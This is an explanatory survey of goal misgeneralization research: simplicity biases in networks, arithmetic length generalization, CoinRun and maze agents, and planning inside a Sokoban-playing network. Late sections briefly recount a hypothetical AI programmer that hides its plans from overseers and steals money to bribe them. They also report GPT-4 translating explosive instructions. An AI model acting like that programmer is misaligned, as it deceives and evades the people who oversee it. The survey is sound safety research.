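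The reason for this tendency is clearest in a very simple network, the random features model. Its neurons have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights, which set how strongly each neuron counts towards the output. These neurons respond weakly to products of several inputs, so with $d$ inputs, a term of degree $k$ requires output weights whose squares add up to something on the order of $d^k$. With 15 inputs, each extra factor in a term multiplies that sum by roughly 15. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest weights that fits the training data, so it uses high-degree terms only where no solution with smaller weights fits.

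Abbe and colleagues proved that the random features model learns the minimum-degree function when it has very many neurons and inputs, the neurons are of a suitable type, and the target depends on only a few of the inputs. They also have proofs for two kinds of linear network, but only when the target is linear and a single input stays constant during training. Their evidence for transformers is experimental. They did ten training runs on each of three target functions of 15 inputs, using transformers that read the whole input at once. On average, the learned functions were very close to the minimum-degree function.

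### Where the low-degree tendency weakens

Some ordinary multi-layer networks learned a mixture of the true function and the low-degree one, and large learning rates could shift the mixture towards higher degrees. Irrelevant inputs also affected what a network learned. In one task, the target was the product of four inputs, one of which was always +1 in training. A transformer that received only those four inputs almost recovered the true product, but when it also received a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the low-degree function instead.

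The placement of the inputs could also affect what the network learned. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers that read from left to right, without position labels, on the product of two out of 16 inputs, again with one of the two always +1. The low-degree function has no product term. When the two inputs came first, starting with the one fixed at +1, the product had a coefficient of 0.55 in the learned function. For most other placements, the coefficient was close to zero.

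The tendency is even less dependable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer to multiply two numbers from the set −1, 0 and 1, using only examples in which at least one of them was 1. The minimum-degree function that fits these examples is $x_1+x_2-1$. The transformer instead learned something very close to a degree-four function that gives the smaller of the two numbers on all nine possible inputs. That is correct whenever one of them is 1, but for −1 and −1 it gives −1, while the true product is 1 and the minimum-degree function gives −3. The error is still systematic, and the learned function is simple to describe, but its degree doesn't reflect that simplicity. Random features models also departed from the minimum-degree function for some types of neuron. Pushkin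 and colleagues proved that these models do learn the minimum-degree function if the inputs are evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the simplest case.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a function is low degree depends on the architecture. In simplified attention models, changing the position encoding changes the building blocks from which a model assembles a function. Each model learns the lowest-degree fit in terms of its own building blocks. The paper also proves that training data alone cannot determine how a task extends to larger inputs. Averaged over every possible extension, any two functions that fit the training data have the same expected error. A network that extends a task correctly must therefore have some built-in tendency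 that happens to suit that task.

### Sums that lose their thousands

In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits, padded with zeros to leave room for longer numbers. The networks soon added new three-digit numbers almost perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers stayed at zero throughout training.

Asked for 1,349 + 2,705, the trained network answered 1,054 instead of 4,054. This is the correct answer to 349 + 705. The rule

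$$(a \bmod 1000)+(b \bmod 1000)$$

reproduced the network's answers for all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000. A network trained to multiply made the same kind of error and gave 128 × 256 = 32,768 as the answer to 3,128 × 4,256.

The thousands digit of both inputs was always zero in training, so gradient descent had no information about how any other digit in that place should affect the answer. When the researchers changed only the inputs' thousands digits, the probabilities the network assigned to each digit of the answer hardly changed.

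Xu and colleagues could also move the error to another digit. A network trained only on numbers ending in zero ignored the last digit of new numbers, which turns 349 + 705 into 340 + 700 = 1,040. When the training numbers had a zero in the tens place instead, the network ignored the tens digit. The original error persisted with larger networks or up to five times as much training data, although all the networks were small by current standards.

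Later work traced the problem to how transformers encode position. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that networks with absolute positions, which give every place in the input its own label, learn a separate rule for each column, so what they learn about the hundreds column does not carry over to the thousands column. Relative positions encode only the distances between digits, so one rule can serve every column. According to their theory, a network with relative positions trained on $n$-digit sums should get fewer than one in $10^{n-1}$ longer sums wrong, with errors occurring when a carry has to travel too far. For three-digit training, this is fewer than one in a hundred. The theory assumes unlimited training, and it does not extend to multiplication, where the calculation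 changes from one column to the next.

*Principled Understanding* also explains why transformers that learn addition modulo 100 can handle longer numbers while those that learn addition modulo 101 cannot. The correct total of 1,349 + 2,705 is 4,054, but a model that ignores the thousands digits adds 349 + 705 and gets 1,054. Both totals equal 54 modulo 100, so ignoring those digits doesn't change the answer. The correct answer modulo 101 is 14, but the truncated total gives 44. Ignoring the thousands digits therefore looks like successful generalization in one task and like a systematic error in the other.

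Better position labels can greatly extend the range of input lengths a network can handle. *Position Coupling* (2024) uses labels that follow the structure of the task, so that digits with the same place value share a label, and reports addition far beyond the training length, in tests with numbers of up to 200 digits. Adding a few long examples to the training data can also help. Chen and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a tiny share of such examples greatly improved performance on long inputs. They suggest that a few five-digit sums among three-digit ones are enough to stop a network from ignoring the later digits.

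### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Parity is harder for transformers, although van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network handled strings a thousand times longer than its training strings.

One version of the problem fits the voting example. If −1 stands for the digit one and +1 for zero, the parity of a string is the product of its digits. Abbe and colleagues studied fixed-length strings with a limited number of −1s in each training example. For two digits and at most one −1, the minimum-degree function is $x_1+x_2-1$, which gives −3 for two −1s instead of 1. The errors grow rapidly with length. For 15 digits and at most ten −1s in training, their theorem implies that the minimum-degree function has an average squared error above a million, although every correct answer is 1 or −1. In an experiment with an ordinary multi-layer network, the weight on the true 15-digit product shrank as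 the training strings contained fewer −1s.

When the strings themselves get longer, researchers are better at predicting which tasks a network will fail than at predicting its individual wrong answers. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its predictions about tasks on C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract counts, check which of two counts is larger, and combine the results with "and" and "not". For example, it can check whether a string of any length has more *a*s than *b*s by counting both and comparing the counts.

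Parity does not reduce to such a comparison. A program could check whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, but it would give a wrong answer at twelve ones, and a program with a longer list would fail at a higher count. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length. They also showed that the class of transformers covered by their guarantees cannot add numbers of arbitrary length, which fits the errors of the addition networks.

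The guarantee applies to an idealized learner that sees every input up to some length, fits them all perfectly, and chooses a network that a particular penalty rates as nearly the simplest. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then once the training inputs are long enough, the learner is also right on inputs twice as long. Real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs, so the theory needs experimental support. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 tasks that involve recognizing patterns in strings. They trained on strings of length up to 50 and tested on lengths up to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 tasks for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. An earlier study had found that a type of recurrent network did well on all 17.

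Finding a C-RASP program by hand, or proving that none exists, takes skill. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) gives a procedure that automatically decides whether a program exists for any given task that a finite automaton can solve. The procedure starts from a table of how the effects of strings on the automaton combine, and tries to rebuild it from components that only count. If this fails, no C-RASP program exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the table.

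Small differences between tasks can change whether transformers generalize to longer strings. In their examples, transformers do so for strings made of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, but not for strings made of *ab* and *aabb*. Suppose a program tracks the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s. In the first task, this difference is −1 both after *b* and after *bba*, where different letters must follow. Counting can separate these cases because after *bba* the difference has reached −2 once more than it has returned to zero on an *a*, while after *b* the two counts are equal. In the second task, the difference is 1 both after *a* and after *aab*. Both blocks return the difference to zero on a *b*, so no comparison of counts can tell these cases apart.

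Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 125 tasks. They trained GPT-2 models on strings of up to 50 letters to report the automaton's state after each letter, then tested them on strings of up to 500. For each task, they tried many network sizes and learning rates. Among the settings that were perfect at the training lengths, they kept the one that did best on the longest strings. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training range on tasks with a C-RASP program, but fell rapidly on the others, usually soon after length 50. Given this selection, poor settings are unlikely to explain the failures. The division was the same when they averaged over several starting weights, used ten times as much data on a subset of 100 tasks, or trained on strings of up to 200 letters in 50 more complex tasks.

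Yang and colleagues used models without position labels and inserted a separator between letters so that a model could not simply read off the last one. The procedure does not yet cover transformers with position labels, and they did not test large language models.

Even where a program exists, the theory does not establish how long the training strings must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for two-layer programs. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, training strings of exponential length are enough, and in the worst case at least one string that long is necessary. A model can therefore be right on every string tested and still make errors on longer ones.

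In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026), transformers trained from scratch to write out their intermediate steps still failed on longer parity problems. Performance on hard tasks of this kind improved when the format marked positions with unique "signpost" symbols and recorded changes in values, so the failures depended partly on how the researchers presented the task.

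### Why consistent errors are not enough

The addition networks add three-digit numbers correctly, even though they could give a lower total each time. This suggests that they don't aim at low totals, although their totals for longer numbers are never too large.

Suppose a second program subtracts the network's total from a budget of 10,000 and reports the remainder, so that a lower total now produces a higher final figure. A system with the goal of a low final figure, and with information about the subtraction, would overstate the total. The addition network would still answer 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705, and the report would show 8,946 left instead of 5,946. Adding the subtraction cannot change the answer, because the network's input consists only of the two numbers.

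Evidence of a goal would be the opposite pattern, in which a system changes its behavior to keep the outcome the same. The route-comparing spacecraft in the earlier thought experiment would show this pattern if it flew around a ridge to reach red ground. None of the errors in this section fits the pattern, but the tasks also gave the networks no opportunity to show it, since each input had a fixed correct answer and nothing depended on what the network did next. The experiments therefore cannot show that networks in general lack goals, but they show that consistent errors can arise without a goal.

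Tracing an error to the training data does not rule out a goal. If an agent learns to seek red objects because every door in training was red, its error comes from the data, but it may still represent redness as an objective. The test is whether explaining the error requires an objective. The random features model's errors clearly don't require one, because the model computes a weighted sum in a single pass. The evidence about the transformers is less direct, since the researchers mostly studied their answers rather than the computation behind them. Still, the constant zeros and the position labels already account for the missing thousands, so assuming a hidden objective would not improve the prediction.

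Whether a systematic error involves a goal may matter little to anyone harmed by it. An addition network could understate a bill by thousands, and the learned voting formula could pass a measure that two of three voters had rejected. Consistent errors can be worse than random ones, because they do not average out and identical copies of a network all make the same mistake. Someone who knew the voting formula could also exploit it by bribing voter 3.

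These are good reasons to test networks outside their training range, whether or not they have goals. But whether a network has goals affects how to prevent the harm. A calculator that checks the totals will catch the missing thousands every time, because the addition network does not respond to being checked. A system that searches for ways to reach an objective might instead look for a way around the check. Developers can also fill the gap in the data or build in what they know about the task. If the voting network had to treat all voters alike, it would have to give the votes −1, −1, +1 the same answer as −1, +1, −1, which is in the training data and has the majority −1. Abbe and colleagues reduced the low-degree tendency with a training penalty based on this kind of symmetry.

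A low-level bias could also influence which goal a network learns. In the maze example, "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training data equally well, just as the two voting formulas do. If training produces a network that searches, the same kind of bias may determine which of the two objectives it represents. The results on votes and sums do not show which one, because no one knows how to measure the degree of "door" or "red" in a network that learns from images.

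## Reinforcement learning agents that competently reach the wrong target

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that skilfully goes to red objects instead of doors. In 2022, two teams reported trained agents that fail in much the same way. Both call this failure goal misgeneralization, but they define it differently.

### Two definitions from 2022

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that earns little reward when its environment changes after training. Its goal has misgeneralized if this happens because the agent "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure instead.

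One definition of goal misgeneralization makes "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. The system is either an agent pursuing some reward from a list of possible rewards, or a device, meaning a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable than the device explanation does. In a simple grid, a path leading straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. For a system that moved at random whenever it was off its usual route, that probability was under 7%.

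The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) covers any learning system, with or without a reward. A system meets it if, in a new situation, the system is able to achieve the intended goal but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. "Able" means roughly that a little extra tuning would make the system do the intended task well.

The ability condition changes how some failures are classified. Suppose an agent has learned to run but not to climb, and someone moves a coin from the end of a level to the top of a ladder. The agent runs past the ladder to the end. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts capably, seems to aim for the end and earns no reward. Shah and colleagues' definition counts it as a capability failure, unless brief extra training would teach the agent to climb.

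Neither definition requires a represented objective, and two of Shah and colleagues' cases outside reinforcement learning show how different the mechanisms can be. One is a toy program that books flights for a user, Alice. It scores every flight and picks the best, so it searches by a represented objective. Alice likes cheap, non-stop, daytime flights, but in both of the program's training examples she took a night flight because it was the only non-stop one. An objective that favours high prices and night flights also fits those choices, and a program that learns it will book an expensive night flight even when a cheap, non-stop, daytime flight is available.

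The other case is an experiment with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as $j+o-6$. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when a user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, 8. This is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering, but a model that merely continued the pattern of the samples, all of which contained questions, would do the same.

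### CoinRun, mazes and keys

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

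Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

The share of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it is looking for them, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a program for *CoinRun* that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. An agent trained in the usual way got it in 59.13%, and the small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. When Shah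 and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's average reward hardly changed. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

In another game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

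They also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. It still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to prefer colour over shape.

### A goal, a habit or a cue

According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the CoinRun agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level". If that means a represented goal, the agent compares possible moves by whether they lead to the end. But the agent might simply have a habit of moving right, or it might steer towards a cue that always accompanied the coin, such as the end wall. In ordinary levels, all three would produce the same behaviour. They lead to different predictions when someone changes the level:

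| Change to the level | Goal of reaching the end | Habit of moving right | Wall as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of barrier blocks the way | Finds a detour, even one that starts by going left | Keeps pushing right | Heads straight for the wall if it is in view |
| The end is now on the left | Goes left | Goes right | Goes to the wall, wherever it is |
| The wall is gone | Goes to where the level ends | Keeps going right | Loses its direction |

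The predictions for a represented goal assume that the agent can still recognize the target and has the skills to reach it. An agent that lacks either ability could fail these tests despite having the goal.

Langosco and colleagues ran a version of the last test by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which is strong evidence that the wall is not its target. This behavior is consistent with a habit of moving right, but also with a represented goal of getting as far right as possible.

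The same experiment casts doubt on the critic as a represented objective, though it is the most obvious candidate. In this kind of training, one output of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates future reward from the current situation. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. If the agent had chosen its moves by these estimates, it would have stayed at the wall, but it moved on. The critic helps train the actor, but the actor does not use the critic's estimates during play.

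Armstrong and colleagues saw their agent reach the right-hand wall and keep jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it. A habit would produce this behavior, but an agent that had already achieved its goal might do anything, including this. The obstacles in ordinary levels also don't force the kind of detour that would be good evidence of a goal. The agent met the same kinds of obstacles in training and could have learned a response to each, like the red-seeking lander but with more rules.

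Some experiments in other environments distinguish a goal from a habit more clearly. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (*Bad Habits*, 2023) trained agents in a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A signal at the start showed which goal earned the reward. The agents learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once they had this habit, they could work out where to go from their position alone, without remembering the signal.

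The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slide from one path to the other. The agents' performance collapsed because they could no longer choose the correct goal. An agent still aiming for the green goal would have crossed back, and both paths were familiar from training. Someone who saw only the end of the run might conclude that the agent wanted the purple goal, but without the ice the same agent would have gone to the green one.

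The agents went to the yellow gem largely because they misread a cue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel alone can't see a red line on a black background, but it can see a yellow gem. It goes to the gem because that is the only object it can detect, not because it ranks colour above shape.

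In a test of this, agents chose between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, although they differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes. Across agents, this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they favoured the yellow gem over the red line. The channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. One agent went for the green line first, the red line second and the yellow gem last, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

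The cheese-seeking agents are harder to classify. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese near the upper right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after controlling for the number of steps needed to get there. A planner comparing route lengths would have no reason to use straight-line distance, so the agent seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues conclude, partly from edits to its internal activity, that the agent has several goals that depend on the context.

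### The objection from behaviour alone

These experiments support the general objection that behaviour cannot establish which goal an agent has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that other objectives might explain what their agents did, that goal misgeneralization can occur in a system that is not a learned optimizer, and that their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimizers.

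Their comparison of agents with devices does not remove the difficulty, because the result depends on which devices are included. The devices in the grid test could observe only the kind of cell in front of them. A table listing a move for every position would lead straight to the goal's old location without comparing routes, but the test did not include one. Inferring search from good generalization is the same error when memorization is the only alternative considered.

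Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a more demanding behavioural test. An agent intends an outcome if it would no longer need its chosen action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said "banana" but continued if the user said "apple".

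One could apply this test to CoinRun by guaranteeing that the agent will reach the end even if it stands still. If the agent kept running, it might be acting out of habit, or it might have failed to understand the guarantee, which would be unlike anything in its training. The test works best for systems that adapt well to changes in their situation, but it can mislead even for those. For example, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have alerted GPT-4 to the text's subject, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

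A common reply to the objection is that competent pursuit of the wrong target is dangerous whatever produces it. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that breaks down can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skills can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. Shah and colleagues give an example in which an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is fairly harmless because doing nothing usually scores about zero. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it kept following even though it could see the penalties accumulate, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

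The reply is right about this kind of harm, which is the same with or without a goal, as is the harm from the addition networks' errors. But the most serious scenarios require more than competence. In one of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical stories, an AI programmer whose goal is to get people to approve its code hides its plans until it is confident that nobody will notice, then steals money to bribe them. To do this, it has to predict what its overseers will do and find ways around them. None of the agents in these experiments did anything like this, and a habit of moving right gives an agent no reason to hide or to resist correction. The CoinRun results therefore show that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended behaviour, but they are weak evidence that trained systems will defend the wrong goals they learn.

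### Recent work on causes and remedies

More varied training prevents the CoinRun failure, but developers have to know which kind of variety to add. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a method that looks for the informative cases automatically. Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese lies outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner earns about 0.99 on average. Ordinary training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well produce this agent.

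Regret is the gap between what an agent earns in a maze and the most any agent could earn there. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in most mazes and 1 in the rare mazes where the cheese is outside the corner. In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, chooses mazes to make the agent's regret as large as possible, while the agent learns to make it small. The adversary will keep presenting mazes with the cheese outside the corner until the agent goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also earns an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever mixture of the same mazes it meets later. They also proved that ordinary training does not guarantee this when mazes with the cheese outside the corner are rare enough.

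Real adversaries are less reliable than the one in the proof. In the cheese experiment, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the mazes had cheese outside the corner, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most advanced method, which could modify mazes and used the true highest possible reward for each, remained robust even when only one maze in 100,000 was informative. But in a version of the keys-and-chests game, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the highest possible reward from experience. The approach also works only if informative situations can occur in training and the reward is correct in them.

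This work reduces the need to identify the wrong goal in advance. The theorem concerns only the reward an agent receives, so it applies equally whether the agent's behavior comes from a represented goal, a habit or a cue. For the same reason, one cannot tell from the method's success which of these it has prevented.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, looks at how training itself creates habits. In CoinRun, the researchers built the misleading connection between coin and wall into the levels. In the icy maze, the agents created one themselves by always taking the same paths. Suau's analysis concerns the advantage function, a standard tool that measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average result in what it treats as the same situation. The strength of each lesson is proportional to

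$$1-P$$

where $P$ is how often that combination of situation and action occurs among those the agent treats as alike. For a routine that makes up 99% of cases the factor is 0.01, and for a rare exception that makes up 1% it is 0.99. Training therefore reinforces the routine less and learns more from the exceptions.

In Suau's experiments, agents trained with the advantage function coped when they had to leave their usual routes, while agents trained on unadjusted estimates of future reward did not. The advantage function cannot be a complete remedy, because the agents in the icy maze still formed habits even though they learned by PPO, a standard algorithm that normally uses it. Suau found that details such as the number of examples per update also matter. In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of every training level, so there were no exceptions to learn from.

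Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict which wrong target an agent will acquire, which neither of the previous two papers does. They trained agents to find one coloured shape in a maze and, in most cases, then a different one. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

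Their model of how these preferences form gives a value to every colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, suppose this level is 4 and both features always rise by the same amount:

| Training | Black | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
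| Black diamond, then red diamond | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Red diamond only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When training on the red diamond begins, the diamond shape already contributes 2, so only 2 more points are needed, and red and diamond gain 1 each. Black keeps its value although it is no longer rewarded, diamond becomes stronger, and red ends up weaker than it would have been without the earlier training. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents. In the full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the set of objects an agent has learned to find.

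In these agents, shape usually influenced choices more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem result had suggested. This may depend on the details of the images and networks. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Because the random seed made such a difference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, some of the preferences might change with a different seed, although the many similar sequences partly guard against this.

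Consistent choices do not imply that the network stores the values in Brown and Young's model. An agent that has learned to steer more strongly towards crosses than towards anything red would choose just as consistently without scoring the two objects and comparing the scores.

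## Networks in which plans and targets have been found

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Looking ahead therefore helps a lot, and researchers have found a network that does it. The network's internals differ from those of an addition circuit in ways that suggest what to look for in other networks.

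The network uses a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its best-studied version has about 1.3 million weights. Its three main layers run three times before each move and carry their results over to the next move. The designers did not build in a search or a simulator of the game. The network learned from rewards of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and from small penalties for taking steps or moving a box off its target.

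### Reading and editing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To find plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

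A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built levels in which the last box could reach its target by a short or a long route. They added the pattern of activity that means "no box will leave this square" along the short route, and the pattern for the first push of the long route at the box. After these edits to the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% after random edits of similar size.

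In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead. Edits to the plan tended to fail when the new push would have trapped a box. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

The addition networks never changed their answers to protect an outcome, so this behaviour is some evidence of a goal. But Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a less interesting explanation. They edited only one square at a time, and the activity for the other squares may still have contained the old plan.

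### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by members of the same group, located the plan without probes. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the grid. The paper identified 59 of them as path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

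The network builds routes from both ends. Suppose a corridor has five squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The network first marks squares 1 and 4 with "right". It marks square 4 because pushing the box right from there would put it on the target. The weights between path channels then copy each mark to a neighbouring square, forward from square 1 to square 2 and backward from square 4 to square 3, which completes the route. Weaker weights add turns, so a route mostly turns where it can't continue straight.

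A route that runs into a wall receives a negative value there. The copying weights carry this value back along the route and erase its last few squares, which lets another route form. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive. In the channels that hold the more distant part of the plan, this stopped the neighbouring mark from fading in 85.1% of cases.

If two routes for the same box remain, channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

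Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. Editing the box and agent channels produced a chosen alternative move in 88.1% of cases. The researchers found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different starting weights.

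### Extra time and larger levels

The network solves more levels if it runs extra computation steps before its first move. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the gain was larger on levels that needed longer solutions. Without them, the network sometimes pushed its first box too early and blocked the level.

The agent also gains time by walking in circles without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved faster while the agent circled than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that most of them serve to give the network more time.

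The same method of building routes works on grids larger than the 10×10 ones used in training, once researchers replace an output stage that accepts only that size. It fails when routes get too long, because the marks fade as they spread. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let the network solve a 40×40 level. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factor as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

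A simplified calculation shows why the factor matters so much. If a mark keeps 80% of its strength with each square it spreads, only about 0.1% is left after 30 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share kept per square to 96%, which leaves 29% after 30 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so marks grow stronger as they spread, including those on wrong routes.

The unmodified network plans, but it fails on the 40×40 level because its marks are too weak for the distance. This is a capability failure, since nothing suggests that the network is pursuing a different target.

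### A plan, a marked target or an objective

The network clearly has a plan, and several of its channels mark where the targets are. But neither the plan nor the markers represent an objective, because neither includes a comparison between routes.

It is unclear whether the network also has such a score. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They could not find a representation of a plan's value, and the levels on which the network needed more time were not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, examined more positions.

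The later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It presents the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer and describes the strength of the marks as a learned value function. Strong marks remain and weak ones disappear, so strength does select among routes.

An experiment in the same paper shows what this strength measures. The researchers gave the network two partly built routes for one box, 13 and 7 squares long, and left each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they take less time to build, and it has no separate measure of length.

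The network plausibly does search, since it builds competing routes and keeps one. If it has an objective, it is a very limited one, roughly "a strong, unobstructed connection between this box and a target". This differs from the training objective, but the difference rarely matters in ordinary levels. The objective also doesn't involve anything outside the puzzle.

A more direct test would be to move a target's mark inside the network, leave the picture of the level unchanged, and see whether a new route forms. Taufeeque and colleagues tried something similar by editing the activity that their probe used to predict the next target. The edits had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases on average, and in 13.2% under the most favourable way of counting. But the probe was fairly inaccurate, so the edits may have missed the relevant activity.

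### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

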